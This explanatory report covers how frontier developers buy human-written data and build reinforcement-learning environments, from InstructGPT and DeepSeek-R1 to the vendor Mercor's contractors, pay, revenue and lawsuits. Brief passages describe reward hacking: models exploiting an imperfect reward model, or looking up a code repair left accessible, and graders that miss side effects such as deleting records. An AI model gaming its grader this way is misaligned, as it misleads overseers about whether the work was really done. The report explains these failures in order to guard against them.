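# Human Data and Reinforcement-Learning Environments as Limits on Frontier Model Training

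## What AI developers need people to make

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its predictions depend on billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses existing text. The developer gathers web pages, code and other documents, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to what the author actually wrote. Nobody has to write anything new for this stage, because the documents already contain the correct next tokens.

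Everything after that, which the industry calls post-training, needs material that mostly would not exist otherwise. People write example answers, compare answers that a model has produced, draw up marking schemes, and build reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are imitation workplaces where a model can attempt a job and get a score. Developers make some of this themselves and buy much of it from data vendors. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Barber and Denain, who cite that report in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, call making environments and tasks "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities". They base this on interviews with 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier developers and smaller, newer model companies, so most of their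 interviewees sell environments or depend on them.

### Written answers and comparisons

Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next token of text such as web pages, not to write helpful replies, so the model does not reliably do what a user asks. One remedy is to train it further on human feedback. Researchers had already done this for narrower tasks such as summarising text. In March 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described how OpenAI had applied the method to a broad range of instructions and turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The quantities below date from that year and are no guide to what developers buy now, but the method is still the easiest introduction to the subject.

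OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test. The contractors wrote the answers they would want a model to give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The training used about 13,000 prompts, most of them written by the contractors.

Next came preference data. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the contractors' work yielded somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. It treats the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

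1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead for A means the person picks A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's actual choices.

The reward model could then score answers in place of the contractors. InstructGPT answered about 31,000 more prompts from customers, the reward model scored the answers, and RL made high-scoring behaviour more likely, with no human labelling at this step. OpenAI also penalised InstructGPT for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model, because a model that optimises hard against an imperfect scorer ends up exploiting the scorer's errors.

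The method worked well enough that other developers followed it. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as strongly. The training data was still noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

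### Tasks with a grader

Some work can be checked without taste or opinion, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program's tests. RL with automatic graders relies on checks like these, and a small software repair shows all the parts of this kind of training.

Suppose a calendar program gives wrong dates in leap years, and an engineer fixes the fault and writes tests that catch it. A builder can turn this into training material by restoring the code to its state just before the fix. The training environment is the sealed-off computer that holds this old code, together with the actions the model can take, which are reading files, editing them and running commands. Each action returns a response and can change the computer's state. The task is an instruction ("leap-year dates are wrong, find the cause and fix it") and a grader. Here the grader is a script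 that runs the tests and gives a score of 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do, and 0 otherwise.

A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task, from reading the instruction to declaring the work finished. A trajectory is the full record of a rollout, including every command, every error message and the text the model wrote. The model makes many rollouts on the same task, and its pass rate is the share that succeed.

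What happens to the scores depends on the algorithm. A well-documented one appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the behaviour in a rollout more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. DeepSeek used groups of 16 rollouts. If four of the 16 repairs succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is nearly +3.9, so a rare success changes the weights more. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A task is therefore useful only for training a model that sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails.

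Tests can also miss differences in quality. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the unit tests while some make better engineering trade-offs. A rubric can capture some of these differences. For the calendar repair, it might award five points for correcting the general rule rather than one date, two for leaving unrelated code alone and one for a clear explanation. A person or a judging model would add up the points. Models can also cheat on tests. If the builder leaves later versions of the code accessible to the model, it may look up the engineer's repair, which is a form of reward hacking.

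The industry uses these terms less consistently than these definitions suggest. Some vendors call the calendar repair one environment, while others use the word only for a collection of such repairs. A count of "environments" therefore means little until the seller explains which it is counting.

### From mathematics to office work

RL of this kind came to public notice on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, the earlier GPT-4o had solved 12% of problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI also reported that performance kept rising as it used more computing power for RL. It said the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pre-training, and that it was still investigating what they were.

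OpenAI did not say which tasks it used to train o1. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the company had published little about the training and reported that observers believed it drew on human-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. Barber and Denain state as fact that o1 trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Both accounts can be true, but the results fit the second because human raters strongly preferred the preview version of o1 for mathematics, coding and data analysis, and did not prefer it for some ordinary writing.

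In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* made a full training recipe public. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, started from a pre-trained model and was then trained without human examples of reasoning. Graders compared final answers with known ones or ran code against prepared tests, and a smaller check enforced the answer's format. Each of the 10,400 updates used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

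Human data remained necessary, even though R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations. The model needed questions with trustworthy answers, and after training it mixed Chinese with English and performed poorly on general writing. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek returned to older methods, using thousands of conversational examples and two reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and safety. The human share of the work still shrank, because another DeepSeek model, rather than contractors, judged the 66,000 answer pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model.

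Grading then spread beyond tasks with a single right answer. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the subscription research firm SemiAnalysis, describes developers using a model to judge answers against a rubric where no exact check exists. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write rubrics for HealthBench, its test of medical answers. Unlike the 2022 contractors, the physicians write down once what a good answer must contain, and a judging model applies those criteria as often as training requires.

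The other extension was to software and office work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named enterprise workflows as a major area of growth. These are tasks like filing an expense report, updating customer records or building a pivot table. A vendor has to simulate the office where such tasks are done, because a list of questions isn't enough. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a PowerPoint clone sold with a rubric for good slides, which consultants or designers might write. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, relaying a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, an invented pillow manufacturer for which the vendor Turing has created salaries, internal emails and staff quarrels. Another simulation, of a wrongful-death lawsuit, includes more than 100 fictional documents.

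Companies and investors are putting money into RL environments, although most of the figures come from sellers. Scale AI, which helped OpenAI find people to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new training-data projects involved RL environments, according to Inc. Russia. In October, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported new funding for a start-up that builds simulated jobs for AI agents. These reports indicate what vendors and their investors expect to sell, but they do not measure how much developers train on such material.

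### Why the internet holds no stock of tasks

Pre-training could draw on the entire internet. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, also from SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) point out that RL has no comparable collection yet and that builders must create most tasks from scratch.

AI developers need people to make training environments because web pages usually record only the outcome of work. A company's annual accounts are online, but the ledgers, half-answered emails and accounting software behind them are not, and neither is a way to tell sound accounts from plausible but wrong ones. A model can learn to predict the next token from the finished document alone, but to practise the job it needs the materials that existed before the document, the tools to work on them, and a way to check the result.

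Code comes closest to being an exception, because programmers keep old versions and write tests, but only a small part of it is usable. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which began with about 450,000 proposed code changes from 30,000 public repositories. It kept those that had adequate descriptions, came with tests, and could be run, with at least one test failing before the engineer's change and passing after it. That left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the starting number. This is still a substantial supply, and DeepSeek trained a later model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. ChinaTalk reports that vendors also spend heavily to buy companies' private repositories, including the record of bugs and repairs. Tax accounting and hospital administration have no similar supply of existing material.

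In an early test of ready-made training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two large public collections of language exercises, FLAN and T0. The resulting models did slightly worse than the one they had fine-tuned on about 13,000 of their own prompts. The test prompts came from OpenAI's customers, which favoured the purpose-made data because it resembled them more closely. But the public collections were a poor match for what those customers wanted. They leaned towards classification and question answering, which are easy to mark but made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

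Tasks also stop being useful as a model improves, because a task that the model always passes gives no further training signal. One stage in the training of Alibaba's Qwen 3 used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, but Patel and Kourabi explain that finding them took extensive filtering and repeated trial runs. Every pair had to be absent from an earlier stage of training and as hard as possible while still within the model's reach. Supply should therefore be measured by the number of tasks that are useful to a particular model at a particular time, and nobody publishes that number.

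### What developers do with an environment

Developers can use the calendar repair task in three ways. In RL, the model attempts the task repeatedly, and the developer uses the scores to update the model's weights. In benchmarking, the developer reports the score without changing the weights. The developer can also train a model to imitate a successful trajectory, which is also supervised fine-tuning, but on a model's work instead of a contractor's.

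RL drives purchases, according to Barber and Denain's interviewees. An employee of one environment start-up roughly estimated that it received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for RL as for benchmarking. The estimate covers requests, not dollars, and excludes imitation. Another interviewee thought that generating training examples might not be driving purchases yet but expected it to matter more. Sellers also know little about how customers use what they buy. When asked how much customers used his environments for RL and how much for producing model trajectories, one founder said it would be "pretty hard to answer".

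Buyers differ in how much they rely on RL and how much on imitation. RL needs a dependable grader and a group of rollouts that differ in quality, while imitation needs only one good trajectory and much less infrastructure. One founder said that developers behind the frontier lean towards imitation for this reason. A buyer can also use both. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica websites to develop its ChatGPT Agent. They also report that such replicas are bought once and reused for later models, and that developers feed old trajectories back into other stages of training. An environment's value is therefore spread over several models and uses, which makes it hard to tell what any one purchase achieved.

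### Four ways an input can limit progress

People in this trade can mean different things by "bottleneck", which need different remedies. For example, a developer might want 10,000 tax accounting tasks for a training run that begins in March.

- Price: vendors offer all 10,000, but at a cost that makes the developer buy fewer and spend the money on something else.
- Quantity: at any price the developer would consider, there are only enough willing and able accountants to produce 4,000.
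- Quality: 10,000 tasks arrive on time and within budget, and in 3,000 of them the grader accepts a wrong tax return.
- Delay: all 10,000 are sound, and they arrive in June.

A bigger budget solves the price problem and may ease the shortage of accountants if higher pay attracts more of them. It helps much less when nobody has noticed that a grader is faulty. There are also tradeoffs between these limits. A developer can usually get tasks sooner by accepting lower quality, or improve quality by paying for more checking.

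Human data can be limited in any of these ways without being the binding constraint, the input whose increase would speed progress most if the others were held fixed. The 6,000 missing tax tasks might have improved the model less than the same effort spent on chips or a better algorithm.

Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's reported $1 billion for environments with a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The companies differ in size, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that environments are cheap relative to the computing used to train on them. Price could still be a constraint, because buyers also spend little on things they find overpriced.

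Their interviewees put far more weight on quality. One founder said that finding experts is not that hard, but managing them and controlling the quality of their work is. Another said that the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required standard held back his revenue. A researcher at an AI developer complained of hastily generated, buggy website clones and of the many useless environments on the market. In such a market, the number of available tasks can rise quickly while the number worth training on barely changes, so quantity and quality need to be measured separately, though sellers tend to quote only quantity.

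Developers also need data and environments quickly, a need that gets less attention than it deserves. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main thing the big data vendors add is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a developer could hire. Developers who pay these vendors a margin are paying for speed. Delays matter more when the product becomes outdated. Jerry Wu, chief executive of the environment start-up Halluminate, told Inc. Russia that the complexity of environments must roughly double every six to eight months if they are to keep improving frontier models. Wu has a commercial interest in saying so, because his company sells new environments. But if he is even roughly right, an environment that takes two quarters to commission, build and check may be too easy by the time it arrives.

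## Recruiting and paying the people

A developer that wants tax accounting tasks needs accountants to write and check them, and often pays a data vendor to find the accountants. Mercor, a San Francisco company that three 19-year-olds started in 2023, is the best-documented vendor because journalists have seen its financial documents and interviewed its contractors. Its practices may not be typical of competitors such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

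### From specification to payment

The developer and the vendor first have to agree on whom they need. "Accountant" is too broad if the tasks concern American partnership returns, and a credential alone is not enough. An environment founder told Barber and Denain that writing good tasks depends more on domain knowledge and prompting skill than on machine-learning skills. A researcher they interviewed thought a very heavy user of coding agents might know the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. A useful specification therefore asks for someone who has done the job recently and has used current models enough to know where they fail at it.

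The vendor then looks for candidates, through job advertisements or in a pool it already has. Mercor built its pool as a recruitment marketplace that matched engineers in India with American companies. It had interviewed 100,000 professionals by early 2024, according to The San Francisco Standard's *San Francisco’s youngest billionaires are betting on a new kind of job*, and it later offered this pool to AI developers.

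A March 2026 feature from The Verge and New York Magazine follows one recruit through the remaining steps. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* reproduces the opening in English, and 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) carries a longer version in Chinese. Katya (a pseudonym) had moved from journalism into content marketing, where she found that AI had automated much of the work. A LinkedIn post offering copywriting jobs led her to a Mercor page, where an AI interviewer named Melvin was waiting for her to turn on her camera. She thought it looked like a scam and closed the tab. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and did the interview. Melvin had a male voice and no face, and asked specific questions about her CV.

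The job offer took another few weeks to arrive. To accept it, Katya had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor then added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were already working. They wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a detailed list of criteria for what made the answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and the results went to other workers for review. Nobody told Katya whose model she was training, and her managers referred only to "the client".

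Software does much of the recruiting, so a small company can run a large workforce. Mercor told the magazine that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. It has around 400 full-time staff, or one for every 75 contractors, according to a Bloomberg report cited in July 2026 by Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models (inference) as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*.

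When a vendor is in a hurry, training on the guidelines suffers most. On a Sunday evening, Katya received her second offer from Mercor, which required her to sign a contract and join an introductory video call 45 minutes later. The job was to rate users' conversations with a chatbot on criteria such as tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published by the Communications Workers of America, reports that American data workers' complaints include inadequate training, unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training time. The publisher is a trade union with an interest in the matter, but buyers should care about these problems too. A buyer can ask how many paid hours each contractor spends on guidelines and trial tasks before producing work that counts.

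### From crowd work to the professions

Training the first chatbots required people who could recognise a helpful answer, and Scale AI and Surge AI hired thousands of them. According to the magazine feature, the resulting chatbots sounded intelligent but were not reliable enough to be of much use. AI companies have since paid billions of dollars to professionals who can write rubrics for work that no automatic test can grade, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement.

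Vendors must recruit experts to judge answers in specialized fields. A general reader can say which of two medical answers is clearer, but it takes a doctor to notice that the clearer one recommends the wrong dose. Contrary Research, which studies start-ups for investors, argues that each new field needs its own process for collecting feedback, with physicians assessing clinical reasoning and lawyers assessing the use of precedent, and that a wider range of expertise is needed as models improve.

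General work still exists. Futurism describes a 30-year-old video editor who spent six months captioning and rating clips for Mercor. Specialists earn far more than such contractors. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Pay is lower still in poorer countries. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home at most $2 an hour. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 for each hour of work.

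| Published | Work | Hourly pay | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Labelling text, Kenya | $1.32 to $2 | Take-home pay | Time |
| October 2025 | All Mercor contractors | About $85 | Average | Mercor |
| November 2025 | Mercor contractors, many with PhDs, law degrees or Wall Street experience | Up to $200 | Ceiling | The San Francisco Standard |
| March 2026 | Copywriting, recruited for Mercor | From $45 | Advertised minimum | beSpacific |
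| October 2026 | Civil rights attorneys | Up to $400 | Advertised ceiling | EconoTimes |

These figures show how far pay depends on where workers live and what other work they could do, since Mercor's average is more than 40 times the highest Kenyan rate. The advertised maximum doubled between November 2025 and October 2026, but this does not establish a trend, because the two figures cover different jobs and most people may receive less than the maximum. We also can't infer from the Kenyan wages what a Kenyan doctor would earn for writing rubrics today.

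### Mercor's accounts

Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, according to company financial documents that Weinberg and Hornstein described in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* (The Information, July 2026). About 91% of it, or some $560 million, came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop.

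Mercor's gross revenue is everything it bills, including what it passes on to contractors. If it charges a developer $100 and pays the contractor $67, its gross revenue is $100 and its net revenue is $33. A staffing agency that counted only its commission would report about a third as much revenue for the same business. The distinction matters when comparing Mercor with a software company, which keeps most of what it bills.

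*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's story, adds that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Bloomberg estimates that contractors get 60 to 70% of billings, according to Outlook Business. So of the $614 million, about $410 million went to contractors and about $200 million stayed with Mercor. Mercor had to pay its own staff and computing bills out of that $200 million, but it has reportedly been profitable since its launch.

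A buyer can also estimate the mark-up from the margin. If a contractor earns $85 an hour and this pay is the only direct cost, the developer pays about $116 an hour at a 27% margin and about $127 at a 33% margin. At the higher margin, the extra $42 pays for recruitment, management and the ability to put hundreds of people on a project within days.

Two versions of Mercor's growth figure have circulated. Weinberg and Hornstein wrote that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than in all of 2025, which implies about $361 million for 2025. 茄子 describes the same 70% as year-on-year growth and also says that the half-year exceeded the whole of 2025. Both of 茄子's statements could be true only if Mercor had taken in $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second. But its annualised revenue rose from $100 million around March 2025, or about $8 million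 a month, to $500 million in September. First-half revenue cannot have been anywhere near $361 million, though that figure fits well as a full-year total. The year-on-year version is probably a mistranslation.

Run rates also make a growing company look larger. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, announced a gross run rate of $2 billion in July 2026, double the figure of four months earlier. Over the first half of the year, Mercor had billed an average of $102 million a month, an annual rate of $1.2 billion. In November, NDTV reported, Foody put the run rate at $3 billion, based on gross sales of $250 million in the latest month. That exceeded the $2.8 billion Mercor had told investors to expect by the end of the year. If the second-quarter margin still held, Mercor would keep about $1 billion of the $3 billion. Foody announced the figure along with a funding round that raised $750 million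 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA (2026).

Multiplying one month's revenue by twelve also assumes that the work will continue. That assumption is less safe for Mercor than for a company selling annual subscriptions, because Mercor depends on a few large customers that can cancel a project at short notice.

Mercor forecasts a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 54% and then 44% of billings for contractors. It expects the increase to come from greater scale and a different mix of business. Mercor could raise its margin by charging customers more for an hour of work, paying contractors less for it, or selling products that need fewer hours of work per dollar billed. Its purchase of the environment start-up Deeptune in July 2026 suggests the last of these.

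### How much labour the money buys

Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day in July 2026. At its average rate of about $85 an hour, that pays for about 47,000 hours of work a day, equivalent to about 5,900 people working eight hours each.

The calculation is rough because the pay rate dates from October 2025 and the daily total from nine months later. The $4 million would have bought only 33,000 hours if average pay had risen to $120 an hour by July, or 67,000 if Mercor had taken on more generalists and the average had fallen to $60. The daily total itself is consistent with the accounts. Over a full year it comes to $1.46 billion, or 73% of the $2 billion run rate, slightly more than the two thirds that Mercor reportedly pays out.

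Few of these people work full time for Mercor. In March 2026, when the magazine reported 30,000 people a week, the gross annual run rate was about $1 billion. Two thirds of that, at $85 an hour, pays for roughly 150,000 hours a week, or an average of five hours per person. The number of contractors is therefore a poor measure of how much work a vendor can deliver. Buyers can compare vendors better by asking how many qualified hours are available each week in the field they need.

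### Whether experts are scarce

A founder quoted by Barber and Denain said that finding experts is not that hard compared with managing them, and Mercor's growth supports this for the broad professions. Mercor was paying contractors about $1.5 million a day in autumn 2025 and more than two and a half times as much by July 2026. If total hours had not increased, average pay would have had to rise from $85 to about $227 an hour, more than the top rate reported in November. Most of the growth must therefore have come from additional hours, and Mercor found people to work them in about nine months.

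A poor job market made recruiting easier. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees taking a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find work. Some of these workers could leave if employers started hiring again.

Recruiters can find even people with unusual qualifications quickly. In 2024 OpenAI's head of human data operations, Shaun VanWeelden, told Foody that the company wanted winners of Mathematical Olympiads to help train its models. Foody recalls that Mercor hired 25 in one day. Foody benefits from telling this story, and VanWeelden has since joined Mercor. Twenty-five people are enough to start a project but may not be enough to produce thousands of problems.

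Mercor's claim to have more than five million experts in its network is harder to interpret, because the 30,000 who worked in a given week are only 0.6% of that number. The rest could be a large reserve, or they could be people who registered once and would fail the screening for any current project.

An advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys doesn't prove a shortage. Lawyers have other well-paid work available, and a vendor has to compete with that work even when there are plenty of lawyers. Rising pay for the same work, or vacancies that stay open despite high pay, would be better evidence, but vendors don't publish data on either.

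Narrow fields could still run short of workers. Suppose that one practitioner in 20 is willing to do this work for five hours a week, and that each task takes six hours to write and review. A country with 500,000 accountants could then produce about 20,000 accounting tasks a week. A specialty with 2,000 practitioners could produce only about 83, so an order for 10,000 tasks would take more than two years. Higher pay might persuade more of the 2,000 to take part, but training new specialists would take too long to help with the order. The founder's remark can therefore be true of most orders but not of a few in small specialties, and a developer that has already trained on the common tasks may need more of the rare ones.

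Good supervisors may be harder to find than people to do the work. A researcher at one of the newer model companies told Barber and Denain that it is "not easy to find people to oversee this data construction". Another interviewee thought that the best task makers are probably people who have created benchmarks that others use, a much smaller group than the accountants or lawyers. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*, an April 2026 article that draws on the magazine feature, describes most of Mercor's managers as young and inexperienced. If the main shortage is of good supervisors, a developer that pays its accountants more will attract more applicants but won't get better tasks.

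### Chatbots, cancelled projects and pay cuts

A contractor who is supposed to spend three hours writing criteria can get a plausible list from a chatbot in a minute. The researcher who complained about supervision also asked, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" If the contractor submits the chatbot's list, the developer pays an expert's rate for a model's output, and any errors in the list become part of the criteria used to train the next model.

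Contractors' temptation to use a chatbot depends partly on how the vendor pays. A fixed price per task rewards finishing quickly, with or without a chatbot. Hourly pay removes that reward but gives contractors a reason to work slowly, or to let the chatbot do the work and bill for the full time. Vendors respond with monitoring software, which may catch text copied from another window but not from a phone. Supervisors who know the field well enough to recognise a generic answer are a better defence, but they are in short supply.

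Vendors can also treat contractors in ways that damage the work. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a manager told everyone it was over. She had been planning around the income and saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. When a project is canceled abruptly, the developer loses several hundred people who have just learned the guidelines. If it later wants similar work, it may have to train new people, and the original contractors who have other choices will be less inclined to come back.

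In November 2025 contractors accused Mercor of dismissing them and then offering them a different project at a much lower hourly rate. AI Productivity, a site openly hostile to Mercor, reports that the earlier project was called "Musen" and had roughly 5,000 people. Mercor said the pay was lower because the new project offered "steadier task volumes" and let people work more hours each week, which may have helped those whose previous project had ended. The episode suggests that workers were not scarce, because a company struggling to find people for this kind of work would be unlikely to try to rehire them for less.

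### Contractors or employees

Vendors generally treat these people as independent contractors, who have no right to overtime pay or employee benefits. In several lawsuits, workers argue that they are legally employees. California's ABC test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business, and has an independent trade or business in that kind of work. The second condition would be hard to meet for a company whose business is selling training data.

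The case that has gone furthest is one that Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, filed against the company in San Francisco in December 2024. He alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, docked their pay when a task ran over its time estimate and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. Scale disputed the claims but agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle. King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* reports that the court has given the settlement preliminary approval. It covers people who worked for Scale while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases, sees the payment as a sign that the ABC test is hard for companies like Scale to pass. However, no court ruled on whether the workers were employees.

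Other vendors face similar claims:

- Surge AI: a proposed class action in California state court in May 2025 accused the company of deliberately misclassifying its workers to gain a "major windfall in labor costs", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025).
- Mercor: Futurism counted three class actions over its use of contractors in the seven months to spring 2026. Another followed in a federal court in Texas on 8 May. Koo (2026), in *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*, reports that it concerns more than 30,000 workers and accuses Mercor of avoiding payroll taxes and benefits.
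- College students: a suit in federal court in California alleges that a company recruiting people to train AI misclassified thousands of students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods, as Morse (2026), in *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says*, reported in July.

A defeat would raise the vendors' costs, and probably their prices. American employers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes of 7.65% on most wages. Mercor pays out $67 of every $100 it bills. If all its workers were employees in the United States, these taxes would come to about $5, and its margin would fall from 33% to about 28%. Overtime and benefits would add further costs.

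The lawsuits also make it riskier for vendors to check whether workers are using chatbots. Screenshots and time-tracking help a vendor show a developer that a person did the work, but workers can use the same records in court as evidence that the vendor controls them. Contractors also sued Mercor over the privacy of such material after a security breach in March 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) lists interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots among the information that the plaintiffs say was exposed. Mercor disputes the claims. Closer monitoring may therefore give developers more reliable work, but it also increases the vendor's legal risk and the amount of sensitive data that could be stolen.

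## Building an environment and its tasks

Once a vendor has recruited accountants, it also needs an environment where the model can do accounting tasks. Filing an expense claim, for example, requires a working expenses program and an employee with receipts. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers usually build the program, while people from the profession design the tasks and write the expected solutions.

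### From a job to a training task

A builder starts by choosing the work to imitate, which determines how much software to build. Copying all of a site like Amazon is infeasible, so *WebHarbor* (2026), a project in which 57 volunteers made working copies of 153 websites, started from the tasks. Each task specified where the model starts and finishes, what it has to see and do on the way, and what should have changed afterwards. Coding agents, which are models that write and run software, then built only the pages and records those tasks needed. For the expense claim, this approach would require a login page, a form, somewhere to upload receipts and a list of past claims, but no payroll system.

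The builder can write the program from scratch or wrap an existing one in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. To imitate a software start-up, *TheAgentCompany* (2024) used open-source programs that anyone can host, including ownCloud for files and RocketChat for messages. Builders can't host commercial products whose owners keep the code private, so they write lookalikes. Meta has built simulations of DoorDash, Etsy and Reddit to train an agent called Hatch, according to The Decoder's *Google and Meta race to build personal AI agents* (2026), which relays a report in The Information.

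Real websites are poor places to train a model, although using them would avoid this work. When the WebHarbor team ran two existing sets of test tasks on live sites, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one set, and 22% of the tasks in the other were out of date because the sites had changed. A model also can't make 16 attempts at cancelling the same real order.

Next, the builder fills the program with data, including plausible wrong choices. If the employee has made only one trip, for example, the model can attach the right receipts without reading them. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) fills its website copies mainly with real records from sources such as Stack Exchange and OpenStreetMap. Some data also has to stay fixed. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), a set of investment-banking tasks, ties each task to a past date and hides everything published later, because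 otherwise the correct valuation would change with the share price.

Every rollout must begin from the same state. If one attempt submits an expense claim and the program saves it, the task is already done when the next attempt starts. Mage-VL-Cowork's replicas prevent this by keeping a read-only snapshot of the database and making a fresh working copy from it before each attempt. A WebHarbor reset takes about seven seconds on average.

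The model also needs a way to act. Kourabi and Patel describe a common arrangement in which a small server connects the model to the program. The server gives the model a list of actions, such as clicking a point on the screen or typing text, carries out the one the model picks, and returns the result. The builder could instead offer direct commands, such as one that creates a claim. These train the model to use a program's own command interface, which many real products also have, while clicking and typing train it to use a screen as an employee would.

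Next, someone writes the task, with an instruction such as "File the receipts from my Leeds trip and charge them to the training budget." The writer then completes it using only the tools and information the model will have, which produces a reference solution and shows that the task is possible. After each rollout, the grader checks that the database contains one new claim with the right total and budget, and that nothing else has changed. Without that last check, a model that also deleted an older claim would still pass.

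Finally, the developer has to run many copies of the environment at once. Each update in DeepSeek's R1-Zero training used 512 rollouts, which is easy when the task is a mathematics question. With the expenses program, each simultaneous rollout needs its own copy, or one rollout's claim would appear in another's list. Kourabi and Patel report that the Chinese developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 instances at a time. If each took two gigabytes of memory, 10,000 would need 20 terabytes.

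Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells tools for building environments, says in Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that the cost of running the simulator often limits how realistic an environment can be. He suggests simplifying whatever the task does not touch. A customer-service agent that handles a few kinds of question can practise on a small stand-in database instead of the millions of records a real company holds. Running costs therefore give builders a reason to keep an environment small, even if coding agents make software cheap to write.

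### Three types of environment

The same steps apply to most environments, but the work and the cost fall in different places.

| | Code repository at a fixed commit | Copy of a website or office program | Professional assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | Engineers, with much of it automated | Developers build the program; people who know the work write the tasks | Experienced professionals, using standard software that engineers set up |
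| What builders can reuse | The tools that install and check repositories | The program and its data | The software, and the files of a shared project |
| Tasks per environment | Often one | From about 20 to several hundred | From one to about 20 |
| Main cost | Finding changes that make valid tasks | The program, unless many tasks share it | Expert hours |

Coding environments like the calendar repair are cheap to build because the software, the reference solution and the tests already exist. Barber and Denain explain that these environments often contain a single task because setting up another environment costs relatively little. The main difficulty is getting old code to run. In SWE-rebench, the collection of coding tasks drawn from public repositories, a model reads each project's setup files and writes installation instructions that list the Python version, the other software the project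 needs and the commands that run the tests.
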